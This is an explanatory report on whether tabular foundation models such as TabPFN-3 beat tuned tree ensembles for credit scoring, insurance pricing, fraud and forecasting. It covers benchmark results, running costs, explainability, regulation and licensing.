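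*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compares the same models on public and private tables. It uses 14 tables of loan defaults and seven of losses after default. Seven of the 21 tables are private. The researchers are nearly all academics and declare no interests. TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of the 14 public tables and six of the seven private ones. Its largest relative gain in AUC, 5.9%, came on a private table of 100,000 loans.

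Seven private tables are a small sample, and the team cleaned them before testing, for example by removing extreme values from the training rows. But the lead doesn't depend on widely studied tables.

In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) used results for TabArena's 51 tables to study whether a company could predict which kind of model will win from properties of its table, such as size and shape. Only one of hundreds of properties had a robust link with the gap between foundation models and the rest, and it didn't help predict the winner on a table left out of the analysis. They also cite work in which a better test no longer showed the patterns that McElfresh and colleagues had found when comparing trees with ordinary neural networks.

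TabArena's 51 tables may be too few to reveal a pattern, and none of them are very large, which is where BeyondArena found the clearest effect. For a table of ordinary size, though, a company probably has to run the comparison itself.

### Have the models already seen the test tables?

*FlexTab* (2026) describes a model trained on roughly 300,000 real tables and checks whether the test tables overlap with the training data. Data fingerprints matched eight of the 158 test tables to tables in the training collection. A looser comparison, which looks for overlapping rather than identical tables, raised the count to 25, or about one in six.

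Language models, and the AI agents built on them, have the same problem. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports signs of contamination in four of eight public tables. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) lists credit-g among the high-risk tables in a common test suite for such models.

However, contamination is a poor objection to the foundation models at the top of the credit study. TabPFN-3, TabICLv2, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL all had a higher average AUC than CatBoost on loan defaults, and all four learned only from artificial tables. Baesens and colleagues checked the two models that had trained on real tables and found three overlaps with their own data, but neither model finished in the top three on either task. Developers can still favour designs that happen to do well on public tables, but private tables offer some protection against that.

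### Tuning and hand-built columns

Academic researchers can't tune a model for as long as a company that has run the same one for years. Baesens and colleagues tried 20 settings for each conventional model on each split, and BeyondArena tried 25. Prior Labs can counter that TabPFN-3 at least matched trees tuned for eight hours in its test, though only on tables with up to 200 columns.

A study of retail sales suggests that more tuning would help the trees less than expected. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, made 557 tuning runs with LightGBM on nine datasets. The final settings lowered the error on all nine in the periods used for the search, but on a later period outside the search, they did worse than the starting settings on five of the nine. Across all the settings they tested thoroughly, the correlation between improvement in the search periods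 and improvement in the later one was only 0.05. A company that has tuned its model for years may have fitted it partly to patterns specific to past seasons.

Hand-built columns are a stronger reason to doubt that benchmark wins hold on company data. On RelBench, LightGBM with such columns did slightly better than TabPFN-2.5 with the same ones, and nobody has published that comparison for the newest models on a large collection of company tables. Analysts also tend to keep the columns that improve the model they already use, so after ten years a company's table suits boosted trees better than a public table does. A foundation model can use the same columns, but it might do better with others that the analysts tried and discarded.

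### Who runs the tests?

*Beyond IID* lists Prior Labs first among its authors' eight affiliations. Four of the ten authors also co-wrote Prior Labs' TabPFN-3 report. Two others helped create TabICL, and one of them, David Holzmüller, also led the work on RealMLP. These interests matter because the curators had to use judgment in choosing the tables, such as when deciding whether a dataset represents a problem that a practitioner would really solve with a tabular model.

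Prior Labs is unlikely to have deliberately favoured its own model, because it published a benchmark on which that model lost. However, the benchmark also gave the company a public target for the model's next version.

Benchmarks run by vendors deserve more suspicion. On Neuralk-AI's TabBench, the company's own paid model, Seldon+, came first of 15. The company lists the datasets, so others could rebuild the test, but customers have reason to give independent studies more weight.

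### Credit: a small lead that grows when data are scarce

The credit study is the strongest evidence of this kind for foundation models. Its default tables have between 1,000 and 532,428 loans, and its loss tables have between 594 and 58,862. Baesens and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They also repeated the default tests with fewer loans and with fewer defaults, and in those runs they used CatBoost's default settings. The table shows average AUCs.

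| Test | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 default tables, CatBoost tuned | 0.750 | 0.764 |
| Nine tables cut to 750 loans | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| The same nine with 30,000 loans | 0.754 | 0.763 |
| Six tables with 15% defaults | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| The same six with 0.25% defaults | 0.683 | 0.718 |

The lead is largest for new products with little history and for portfolios where hardly anyone defaults. The lead on low-default portfolios is surprising because McElfresh and colleagues had found that rare classes favoured trees over ordinary networks. CatBoost fell slightly below logistic regression when only one loan in 400 defaulted, though tuning might have prevented some of that drop.

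CatBoost won on one of the larger tables, Home Credit's 307,511 loans. TabPFN-3's gain was tiny on some other large tables, including one of 80,000 co-branded credit cards, where it was 0.2%.

For losses after default, the usual measure is R², the share of the variation in losses that the predictions explain. TabPFN-3 averaged 0.537 and CatBoost 0.487. Part of this gap may come from how the study prepared wide tables. If a table still had more than 99 columns after filtering, the team replaced them with at most 99 weighted mixtures of the originals, called principal components. When Grinsztajn and colleagues mixed columns by rotating their tables, the trees lost their lead and fell behind. TabPFN-3's two biggest relative gains in R², 49.5% and 15.8%, came on private tables with 256 and 202 columns and fewer than 800 rows each. Having so few rows would also favour a foundation model, so the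 study can't separate the effect of table size from that of mixing columns.

TabPFN-3 also predicted too few defaults on all 14 tables, by 1.42 percentage points on average, an error that AUC doesn't measure. CatBoost predicted 1.27 points too many. If a bank had $100 million of loans and expected to lose half the value of each one that defaulted, underpredicting defaults by 1.42 points would leave its reserves about $700,000 too low. The bank would need to correct the level of the predictions in a separate step, but banks do this routinely, so the error needn't rule out the model.

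The study's main weakness is that training and test loans come from the same periods. A lender wants to know about next year's borrowers.

### Insurance: a third method wins

*Is TabPFN the Silver Bullet for Insurance Pricing?* (Deprez, Verbeke and Verdonck, 2026) reached a less favourable conclusion. Verbeke and Verdonck also worked on the credit study, so the difference doesn't reflect a general preference for or against foundation models.

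Insurers usually price a policy by multiplying the expected number of claims per year by the expected cost of a claim. Policies don't all last a year, though. A driver who cancels after six months should have about half as many claims as an otherwise identical driver who stays for twelve. The time insured is called the exposure, and *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) writes the expected number of claims as

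$$\hat{\lambda}(x_i) = E_i \exp\big(f(x_i)\big)$$

where $E_i$ is the exposure of policy $i$ and $f$ predicts the logarithm of its yearly claim rate from the driver's characteristics. Doubling the exposure always doubles the expected claims. The model doesn't have to learn this.

XGBoost and generalized linear models (GLMs), the traditional method of actuaries, can use this formula, but TabPFN can't. Dividing claims by exposure doesn't solve the problem, because a driver with one claim in one month would appear to have 12 claims a year. Deprez and colleagues therefore gave TabPFN the exposure as an ordinary column and had it predict claims for a full year. TabPFN had to learn the proportional relationship between exposure and claims from data in which most policies have no claims. It also treats every row as equally informative, although an average cost based on five claims is more reliable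 than one based on a single claim.

They tested the models by five-fold cross-validation on a French motor portfolio of about 678,000 policies and a Belgian one of about 163,000. The cost tests used only policies with claims, 24,944 French and 18,276 Belgian. They scored predictions of claim numbers by Poisson deviance and predictions of costs by gamma deviance. Both measure how badly predictions fit the actual claims, so lower is better.

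| Model | Claims, France | Claims, Belgium | Cost, France | Cost, Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 0.296 | 0.551 | 1.755 | 2.046 |
| XGBoost | 0.344 | 0.583 | 1.598 | 2.055 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 0.379 | 0.563 | 1.654 | 2.092 |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.343 | 0.626 | 1.737 | 2.041 |

The GLM predicted claim numbers best in both countries. XGBoost and TabPFN-3 were nearly tied in France, and in Belgium TabPFN-3 did much worse than the older TabPFN. For claim costs, XGBoost had the lowest deviance in France and TabPFN-3 had the lowest in Belgium. TabPFN-3's lead over the GLM there was only 0.005, which means little because the scores vary by more than 0.06 between folds.

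XGBoost ran with fixed settings from an earlier study, so this was a weak test of trees. *Tab-TRM* (2026) introduces a small network with exposure built into its formula, and Burning Cost reports that this network had a deviance about 2.1% lower than a GLM's on the French portfolio, though that comparison also used random splits. A foundation model that handled exposure properly might do much better than TabPFN did here.

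Pricing rules cause a different difficulty. The European Union has barred insurers from charging men and women different prices on new policies since December 2012. Since January 2022, UK home and motor insurers have had to offer renewing customers a price no higher than an equivalent new customer would get. An insurer may also have its own rules, for example that the price must never fall when a driver reports another accident.

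A GLM multiplies a base price by a factor for each characteristic, so the insurer can read off a factor, cap it or set it to 1. XGBoost can force predictions to move in only one direction as a column's value rises. With TabPFN, the insurer can leave a column out but has no comparable way to limit the effect of a column that stays in.

UK motor insurance pricing also involves about 1.7 million postcodes and 60,000 combinations of make and model, according to Burning Cost. CatBoost has a well-tested way of encoding columns with many categories, while all the foundation models in Neuralk-AI's tests lost accuracy with only 1,000.

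### Fraud, late payment, customer losses and demand

Independent evidence on fraud is limited. Payment companies publish results for their own transaction models, and the public benchmarks contain only a few fraud tables. The credit study provides some indirect evidence, because fraud is about as rare as defaults were in its most extreme test. But the study created that rarity by deleting defaults from ordinary loan portfolios. Fraudsters also change their methods when a bank starts catching them, which borrowers mostly don't do.

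Recent work on invoices puts its effort into the columns and mostly doesn't try foundation models:

- *Predicting Invoice Dilution in Supply Chain Finance* (2026) deals with buyers who pay less than the invoiced amount. XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.92 on later time windows, using only history available before each prediction.
- *Temporal Graph Learning for Forecasting Invoice-Network Liquidity Exposure* (2026) tests four kinds of tree ensemble and two linear models on later years, without tuning them for accuracy.
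- *Financial Management System for SMEs* (2025) describes a live system for small firms. It trains a separate support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, for each business.

The last of these looks like a good opportunity for a foundation model, since each small firm has few past invoices and somebody has to train a model for every firm.

*Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems* (2026) compares TabFM with boosted trees at predicting which customers are about to buy less. When both used the same 8,192 training rows, TabFM had an AUC of 0.80 and the trees had 0.75. With the full training set, the trees reached 0.78. A company would use all its rows, so the smaller gap is the relevant one.

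The choice of target mattered far more than the choice of model. The original labels compared each customer's purchases with those of the previous period, so an ordinary seasonal dip counted as a decline. TabFM learned these labels almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.96. But it scored only 0.45 at identifying customers who were really in decline, and the trees scored 0.42, both worse than chance. Comparing purchases with the same season a year earlier fixed the problem for both models.

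Trees have held up better in demand forecasting. *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (2025) found XGBoost and LightGBM clearly ahead of deep learning in most of its scenarios. Iyer and Dabbeeru tested forecasts 28 days or eight weeks ahead on public data from four retailers, including 30,490 product-and-store series from Walmart. Their error measure gives more weight to products with higher sales. Tuned versions of LightGBM and the researchers' own neural network beat models including three pretrained forecasters, TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and Timestral.

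These forecasters were trained on time series, not tables, and ran without tuning, so the result is weak evidence about TabPFN-3.5 or TabFM. Averaging TimesFM with the two tuned models still improved forecasts for individual products in individual stores on six of the nine datasets. For products left out of its training data, LightGBM predicted as little as two thirds of actual sales, and most of that shortfall came from using the product's label as a column.

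### How small a gain can a company detect?

Many of the gains in these studies are around 0.01 in AUC or less. Suppose a lender tests a model on 21,000 loans, of which 1,000 defaulted, and finds an AUC of 0.80. Another 21,000 loans from the same population would give a slightly different figure. Hanley and McNeil's formula from 1982 estimates the typical size of that variation, the standard error:

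$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_0-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_0 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

Here $A$ is the AUC, $n_1$ is the number of defaults and $n_0$ is the number of repaid loans. With $A = 0.80$, $Q_1$ is 0.667 and $Q_0$ is 0.711. The three terms in the numerator are then about 0.16, 26.6 and 1,422. Dividing their sum by 1,000 × 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0085.

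The number of defaults limits how far the standard error can fall. With ten times as many repaid loans and the same 1,000 defaults, it would fall only to 0.0084.

Now suppose a new model has an AUC of 0.805. If the lender tested the two models on separate sets of loans, the standard error of the difference would be 0.0085 × √2, or 0.012, and a gain of 0.005 would disappear in the noise. If both models score the same loans, they tend to stumble over the same odd borrowers, and much of the noise cancels. With a correlation of $r$ between the two AUC estimates, the error of the difference is

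$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \text{SE}\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

For $r = 0.95$, the standard error is about 0.0027. A gain of 0.005 is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96, so a trial of this size would confirm a true gain of that size slightly less than half the time. To have an 80% chance of confirming it, the lender would need about 2,300 defaults, or about 45,000 if each model were tested on a separate set of loans.

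The correlation of 0.95 is an assumption. A lender can estimate its own correlation by repeatedly resampling the test loans and recalculating both AUCs. In the study of declining customers, the test set had 559 positive cases, which gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.011. TabFM's lead of 0.02 over the trees trained on all the data is therefore less certain than it looks.

### What would a fair trial contain?

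A trial should compare the foundation model with the company's best current model, retrained on all data available up to the trial's start date. The model in production may have been trained a year ago. If the company compares that version with a foundation model given last month's records, it will credit the foundation model with an improvement that comes from newer data.

All the test cases should come after that date, and the company has to wait until it knows their outcomes. That takes a few weeks for an invoice and a year or more for many loans. *MaskTab* (2026), which describes a pretrained network for industrial data such as credit risk, splits its later test cases by month. The monthly split is worth copying because it can show whether the new model's lead is shrinking, and a lead that shrinks every month could be gone before the model has paid for itself.

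Both models should get the same columns, computed only from what the company knew at the moment of each prediction. Because the existing columns may suit the trees, a second round could allow the same number of hours to build new columns for each model. The company should settle every choice, including any correction to the level of the probabilities, before it looks at data from the test period.

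Finally, the result should be expressed in money. Suppose the lender above rejects the riskiest fifth of its 21,000 loans, loses $5,000 on each default and earns $300 on each loan that a customer repays. If the scores of good and bad borrowers follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.80 catches about 608 of the 1,000 defaults, and one with 0.805 catches about 617. With the second model, the lender replaces nine defaults with nine good loans, a gain of about $48,000 to weigh against the cost of switching.

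A shop can lose more by ordering too little than by ordering too much. Iyer and Dabbeeru simulate store orders in which each unsold unit costs 1 and each missing unit costs 1, 4 or 19, depending on how much the shop wants to avoid empty shelves. The forecast with the lowest average error may not be the best one when running out costs 19 times as much as overstocking.

A lender faces another problem because it learns outcomes only for the loans it granted. It can't tell from past records whether the new model would be right about applicants the old one turned away. To find out, it would have to approve a small random sample of them and accept the losses.

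## Where they disagree: cost, speed, explanations and the law

A lender that expects to gain $48,000 from a better model must subtract the cost of running it. A company that uses boosted trees pays mostly at the start, when it tunes them, and can then score new rows very cheaply. A foundation model needs almost no preparation, but it uses the training rows for every prediction and usually needs a graphics card. The choice depends on how many predictions the company makes between updates, how fast it needs them, and what it has to tell regulators and customers.

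### Fitting and predicting on the same tables

Grabocka lists running times for 98 of BeyondArena's classification tables. The table below gives some of them, in seconds. CatBoost's fitting times appear to include its tuning, and the prediction times cover all the test rows.

| Table | CatBoost, fit | CatBoost, predict | TabPFN-3, fit | TabPFN-3, predict | TabICLv2, fit | TabICLv2, predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
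| credit-g | 303 | 1.3 | 22 | 1.1 | 12 | 0.7 |
| GiveMeSomeCredit | 1,175 | 2.9 | 253 | 46.2 | 125 | 22.0 |
| Lending Club loans | 149,009 | 111 | 14,856 | 2,447 | 5,934 | 641 |
| Card fraud | 175,089 | 190 | 5,279 | 681 | 30,517 | 4,449 |
| Median of all 98 | 1,016 | 1.5 | 51 | 1.9 | 24 | 1.0 |

On a typical table, TabPFN-3 fits 20 times faster than CatBoost and predicts about as fast. On the fraud table, CatBoost took two days to fit, while TabPFN-3 took an hour and a half. But TabPFN-3 took more than three times as long as CatBoost to predict on that table, and 16 times as long on GiveMeSomeCredit.

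The number of prediction runs after which trees take less total time is the fitting time TabPFN-3 saves divided by the extra time it takes per prediction run. For GiveMeSomeCredit this is (1,175 − 253) / (46.2 − 2.9), or about 21 runs, and for the fraud table it is about 346. A lender that scored a batch this size every day and refitted once a year would save time with trees on the first table and spend about the same time with either model on the second. Trees would become cheaper after fewer runs than this, because an hour on a graphics card costs more than an hour on an ordinary processor. The two days spent fitting CatBoost on the fraud table also produced a more accurate model, with one minus AUC at 0.087 compared with 0.101 for TabPFN-3.

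Foundation models differ greatly in speed. TabICLv2 was the fastest of the three on most tables but needed more than eight hours to fit the fraud table. According to Neuralk-AI, the ten best entries on TabArena take from under 0.1 to over 8 seconds to predict 1,000 rows. The slow ones aren't always the most accurate. For example, TabPFN-3.5 beats TabFM on TabArena in about a tenth of the time.

### Predicting one payment at a time

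Prior Labs measured TabPFN-3's prediction time at 0.1 to 3 milliseconds per row on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre graphics card. The test used a cache of the training rows, batches of 100 rows, and a single ensemble member without preprocessing. TabPFN-3 averages eight members by default, so a full prediction uses roughly 0.8 to 24 milliseconds of the card's time.

At a million training rows, the cache takes about 7 gigabytes per member, or 56 for all eight, which fits on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Building it takes about 107 seconds per member. The previous version needed much more memory. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that that model's cache takes 6.1 kilobytes of graphics memory and 48.8 kilobytes of ordinary memory for each cell of the training table. A table of 100,000 rows and 100 columns would therefore need 61 gigabytes of graphics memory and 488 gigabytes of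 ordinary memory.

Batches help because the card can read the cache once for all 100 rows. For a single row, the time depends mainly on reading the cache from memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading 7 gigabytes takes at least 2 milliseconds, and reading eight members' caches takes more than 16. The standard TabPFN-3.5 takes as long as TabPFN-3, whose cache is about the same size. A faster variant, TabPFN-3.5-Fast, cuts the time for a single row to about a third.

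Whether 16 milliseconds is too slow depends on the system. *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) says a fraud scorer needs to answer in under 2 milliseconds. Some payment systems allow longer, but the scorer gets only part of the time between a customer tapping a card and the shop getting a response. A loan application can wait several seconds.

### A card network and a small firm

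Tanna and colleagues measured 1.2 milliseconds for CatBoost on one processor core. If every payment took that long, a card network that scores 500 million payments a day would need about 167 core-hours a day. At an assumed price of $0.05 per core-hour, that would cost about $8. Seven cores could handle the work if payments arrived evenly.

At 0.8 to 24 milliseconds per payment, TabPFN-3 would need 111 to 3,333 graphics-card hours, or the equivalent of 5 to 139 cards running all day. That would cost $330 to $10,000, which is 40 to 1,200 times as much as CatBoost. Both models would need more hardware for busy hours.

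The foundation model costs many times more to run than the tree ensemble, but the amount is small for a business of this size. If the average payment is $40 and 5 cents of every $100 is lost to fraud, the network's customers lose $10 million a day. A model that prevented another 1% of these losses would save $100,000 a day, at least ten times its computing cost.

Delay is harder to fix with money. At a card network handling 5,800 payments a second, a batch of 100 fills in 17 milliseconds. Even if eight GPUs ran the model's eight ensemble members in parallel, processing the batch would take another 10 to 300 milliseconds. The network also has far more history than the model can use. A million training rows would hold about three minutes of its payments, whereas trees can learn from a much larger sample. The network would have good reason to keep its trees, or at least to use them for the first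 decision and send only doubtful payments to a slower model.

A small firm might make 20 forecasts on the first of each month, refitting every model on the latest data. If each table took as long as the median table above, CatBoost would need 5.7 hours and TabPFN-3 would need 18 minutes. CatBoost would cost $2.26 on a rented eight-core machine at $0.40 an hour, and TabPFN-3 would cost $0.88 on the H100.

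The firm cares about an analyst's time rather than either sum, and 20 models that need no tuning could save several hours of that time every month. This is probably the strongest economic case for foundation models, and it applies to many firms that have never had a data scientist to build tree models. The saving is smaller if a firm tunes its trees once and leaves the settings alone.

### Teaching a tree ensemble to imitate the network

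Distillation can avoid the delay. The company trains a tree ensemble to imitate a foundation model's predictions, then runs only the trees.

The benefit comes from the teacher's probabilities. Suppose two customers both paid an invoice late, but the teacher gives one a 95% chance of being late and the other 55%. Ordinary training labels both invoices 1, for late. Trees trained on the teacher's probabilities can learn that the second was a borderline case.

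A foundation model that takes its training rows as input is awkward to use as a teacher for tree ensembles. If it scores an invoice whose outcome is already in its input, it can copy that outcome, and it gives the true class a probability above 99.9%. The trees then learn nothing beyond the original labels. Tanna and colleagues avoid this with five-fold cross-validation, so that the teacher predicts each row without that row's label in its input. The trees then learn from a mixture of 70% teacher probabilities and 30% true outcomes.

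The team, at Lexsi Labs, tested this on 153 public classification tables with a median of about 3,200 rows:

| Model | Average AUC | Time to predict |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2, the teacher | 0.908 | 151 ms, graphics card |
| XGBoost taught by TabICLv2 | 0.882 | 1.9 ms, one processor core |
| CatBoost | 0.876 | 1.2 ms, one processor core |
| XGBoost | 0.872 | not listed |

Tanna and colleagues say the student keeps 96.5% of the teacher's AUC. This understates the loss, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The teacher leads CatBoost by 0.032 and the student leads it by 0.006, so about four fifths of the advantage disappears. The student keeps a little over a quarter of the teacher's lead over XGBoost trained in the usual way.

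The student beat CatBoost on 51% of the tables, by an average of 0.021, and lost by an average of 0.010 on the others. Almost all of the gain came from tables with 21 columns or fewer, where its average lead was 0.011, compared with 0.001 on wider tables. On a table about internet advertisements with 1,558 columns, the teacher did slightly worse than CatBoost (0.972 against 0.978), and the student scored only 0.950.

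Even the small average lead might disappear if the CatBoost baseline were properly tuned. The team calls it tuned in the abstract, but ran it with the same fixed settings on every table. Puzzlingly, when the student was a small neural network, it did better on five tables if it learned only from the true outcomes (0.863) than if it used the teacher's probabilities (0.829). Five tables are too few to prove much, but the result gives a company a reason to test training on true outcomes alone.

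Prior Labs reports better results from its distillation engine, which turns TabPFN into a tree ensemble or a small network for one particular table. On the company's internal collection of tables with up to 10,000 rows, both the ensembles and the networks still beat boosted trees tuned for an hour. Prior Labs says they keep most of TabPFN's accuracy, but it doesn't say how much they lose and keeps the method secret. Its test used stronger trees than Tanna's did, but outsiders can't repeat it.

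A distilled model also lacks one of the main attractions of a foundation model, which is that the company can respond to changes in customers' behaviour just by adding last week's rows to the input. Instead, the company has to run the teacher again and train new trees.

### Who wins if the network teaches the trees?

A bank that distils TabPFN into a tree ensemble still uses trees in its live system, so it keeps its software, its processors and much of its existing approval process. Prior Labs lists regulatory limits on changing the type of model as one reason to distil, and it has announced that it would supply distilled models to the German lender Creditplus for car loans (Prior Labs, 2026).

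But the bank would also be paying for a foundation model, and would presumably stop if ordinary trees predicted as well. The fair test compares the student with trees that the bank trains directly on the same data with the same effort. If the student does better, the foundation model has improved the predictions without replacing the trees, and a count of live models by type would not show its contribution.

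Published uses don't show much about what banks run either. By May 2026 Prior Labs had collected more than 200 published applications of TabPFN, 98 of them in healthcare and the life sciences and only seven in financial services. The company believes financial firms use the model more than this suggests but rarely publish. That is plausible, and their use of tree models would be underreported as well.

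### Explaining a prediction

Lenders often have to explain individual decisions. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which assigns each column a share of the difference between one applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

Suppose the average applicant has a 5% risk of default. Knowing only that an applicant has high debts raises the estimate to 9%. Knowing only that she recently missed a payment raises it to 11%, and knowing both raises it to 21%. If the debts are counted first, they add 4 points and the missed payment adds 12. If the missed payment is counted first, it adds 6 points and the debts add 10. Averaging the two orders gives 7 points for the debts and 9 for the missed payment, which add up to the 16-point rise from 5% to 21%.

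With $n$ columns, the value for column $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all columns and $v(S)$ is the prediction when the model knows only the columns in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the columns in $S$ come before column $i$.

Twenty columns have more than a million subsets, so a direct calculation quickly becomes impractical as columns are added. For tree models, an algorithm called TreeSHAP avoids this problem by following all the subsets down each tree at once. The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of trees times the leaves per tree times the square of the depth. For 300 trees of depth 6, this is at most 300 × 64 × 36, or about 700,000 steps, which takes a processor a few milliseconds.

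A transformer has no such structure, so software has to estimate the values by running the model on many subsets. Prior Labs reports that caching makes this up to 120 times faster for TabPFN-3. Explaining one prediction takes 1.08 seconds with 200,000 training rows and 500 columns.

Explaining every decision would take too long for 500 million card payments, but a lender may need to explain only its refusals. If it turns down 2,000 applicants a day, the explanations take 36 minutes. Explanation time is therefore a weak argument against using foundation models for loans.

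Reproducing an old decision takes more work with a foundation model than with a tree ensemble. A tree ensemble is a small file that a lender can archive. A foundation model's prediction also depends on the training rows it is given, so the lender has to keep the exact rows behind each refusal, along with the model version and settings. If the lender adds new loans every night, it needs a record of every night's table. But removing a person's record is easier with a foundation model, because the lender can delete the row and rebuild the cache, while a tree ensemble needs retraining.

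### What a refused borrower must be told

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender can't give "you failed to reach the required score" as a reason. It must name the main factors it actually used, such as high debts or a recent missed payment. The official commentary on the regulation suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It doesn't require the lender to explain how each factor lowered the score.

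These duties are the same for a tree ensemble and a foundation model. A lender could rank the Shapley values of either and report the columns that most raised the applicant's predicted risk. It would still have to check that the result makes sense, because two columns that carry nearly the same information can split the attribution between them and both drop off the list. A lender that uses a distilled model should explain the trees rather than the teacher, since the trees produced the decision.

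Automatically created columns may be a bigger obstacle to explaining decisions than the type of model. For example, "number of distinct codes per branch" is hard to turn into a reason that a borrower could understand, whichever model uses it.

### Rules for banks and insurers

American bank regulators relaxed their approach to models on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new version as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes.

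The new guidance recommends that banks match their controls to their size and to the complexity and risk of their models, but it sets no enforceable standards. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". It is therefore hard to argue that the guidance prevents a bank from replacing its tree ensembles. A bank's own validation team may still object, and laws such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still apply.

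The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). Those probably include XGBoost and tabular foundation models that return a probability of default. The status of an AI agent that writes a bank's columns is less clear, because the guidance excludes the agent but may cover the finished prediction program.

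The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It classes AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. It also classes systems for pricing and risk assessment in individuals' life and health insurance as high-risk, but does not list motor insurance. The credit category covers only natural persons, so it excludes scoring a company's invoices.

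High-risk systems need risk management, technical documentation, logs and human oversight, and people affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. The act as passed in 2024 set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

The act doesn't exempt boosted trees, so a lender can't avoid it by keeping XGBoost. The lender may find the documents easier to write, though, because it trained the trees itself, whereas it would need a supplier's help to describe how a foundation model was trained. A product such as TabPFN's Thinking mode could be particularly hard to document because Prior Labs keeps its workings secret.

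### Licences

Anyone can use XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost commercially without paying. Many foundation models come with restrictions, even when their developers let people download them.

Prior Labs releases the code for TabPFN-3.5 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but the trained weights have a separate licence that bars commercial and production use. The ban also covers the model's outputs and derivatives, so a company probably can't get around it by distilling the model into trees. A firm may test the model on its own data for free, but may not use the results for "competitive benchmarking for procurement decisions". This seems to rule out the most useful kind of trial, comparing TabPFN with the firm's current model to decide whether to buy it. The firm needs a commercial agreement for that comparison and for live use.

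Neuralk-AI allows internal business use of its small model, Seldon-Mini, but limits the more accurate Seldon to non-commercial research and evaluation. Seldon-Mini ranks seventh on TabArena, three places below Seldon, so a company that chose it to avoid a licence fee would lose some accuracy but still have one of the strongest models available.

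## What follows for forecasts of AI in commerce and finance

A sceptic about AI's economic effects could argue from the long success of tree ensembles:

1. Much of commerce and finance runs on predictions from ledgers and customer records.
2. Modern AI doesn't beat tree ensembles at those predictions.
3. Forecasts of AI's reach into commerce and finance are therefore too high.

Step 2 was a fair summary of the evidence in 2022, but it is now true only in some cases. Even if it were true in every case, the conclusion would not follow, because much of what the forecasts count isn't prediction from tables.

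### Do commerce and finance run on ledgers?

In *Why SAP bet €1bn on Prior Labs*, Constantin (2026) reports an estimate by Sean Kask, SAP's chief AI strategy officer, that tables hold about 20% of business data but generate 80% of a company's value. It is hard to see how anyone could measure such a split, and SAP sells the software that holds the tables. But the tables do matter, because lenders, insurers and shops lose a lot of money when they misjudge borrowers, drivers or demand.

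A valuable decision may leave little work for AI to take over. Few people still score loan applications by hand, and at the speed Tanna and colleagues measured for CatBoost, one processor core can score 80,000 of them in about a minute and a half.

Most people who work with ledgers do tasks that no credit model does. Accountants spend much of their time recording, matching and explaining past transactions. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of close to 1.6 million accountants in the United States in 2024 and about $700 billion a year in accounting revenue worldwide.

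### Does modern AI lose to trees?

On public benchmarks, the newest foundation models usually beat tuned tree ensembles on tables with up to about 100,000 rows. Trees have been more competitive on larger tables and in demand forecasting, though ordinary neural networks often beat them on the larger tables.

Forecasts also depend on whether "modern AI" includes tree ensembles, which are a form of machine learning. If it does, AI reached credit scoring years ago. A forecaster who counts only neural networks should expect modest further gains there, because tree ensembles have already produced the easy ones. Under either definition, the success of tree ensembles is a poor reason to think that lending resists automation, because they do credit scoring well.

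### The value of a slightly better model

Suppose a lender makes 80,000 loans of $10,000 each and loses half, or $5,000, of each loan that defaults. With its current tree ensemble, 3.0% of borrowers default, so it loses $12 million on 2,400 loans. If a better model lowers the default rate to 2.9% while the lender makes the same number of loans, 80 fewer borrowers default and the lender saves $400,000.

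The saving is probably far more than the model costs to run, but it is only 0.05% of the money lent.

A slightly better model could achieve this. Suppose the lender had 100,000 applicants, 6,000 of whom would have defaulted, and chose its 80,000 borrowers by rejecting the riskiest fifth. If the scores of good and bad applicants follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.800 gives a default rate of 3.0% among the borrowers, and about 0.807 gives 2.9%. TabPFN-3's average lead over tuned CatBoost in the study by Baesens and colleagues was 0.014, twice the increase the lender needs. A saving of this size is realistic if the lead holds on later loans.

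The savings also can't exceed $12 million, which is 1.5% of the money lent. A model would have to reject every future defaulter to save that much, and no real model will come close.

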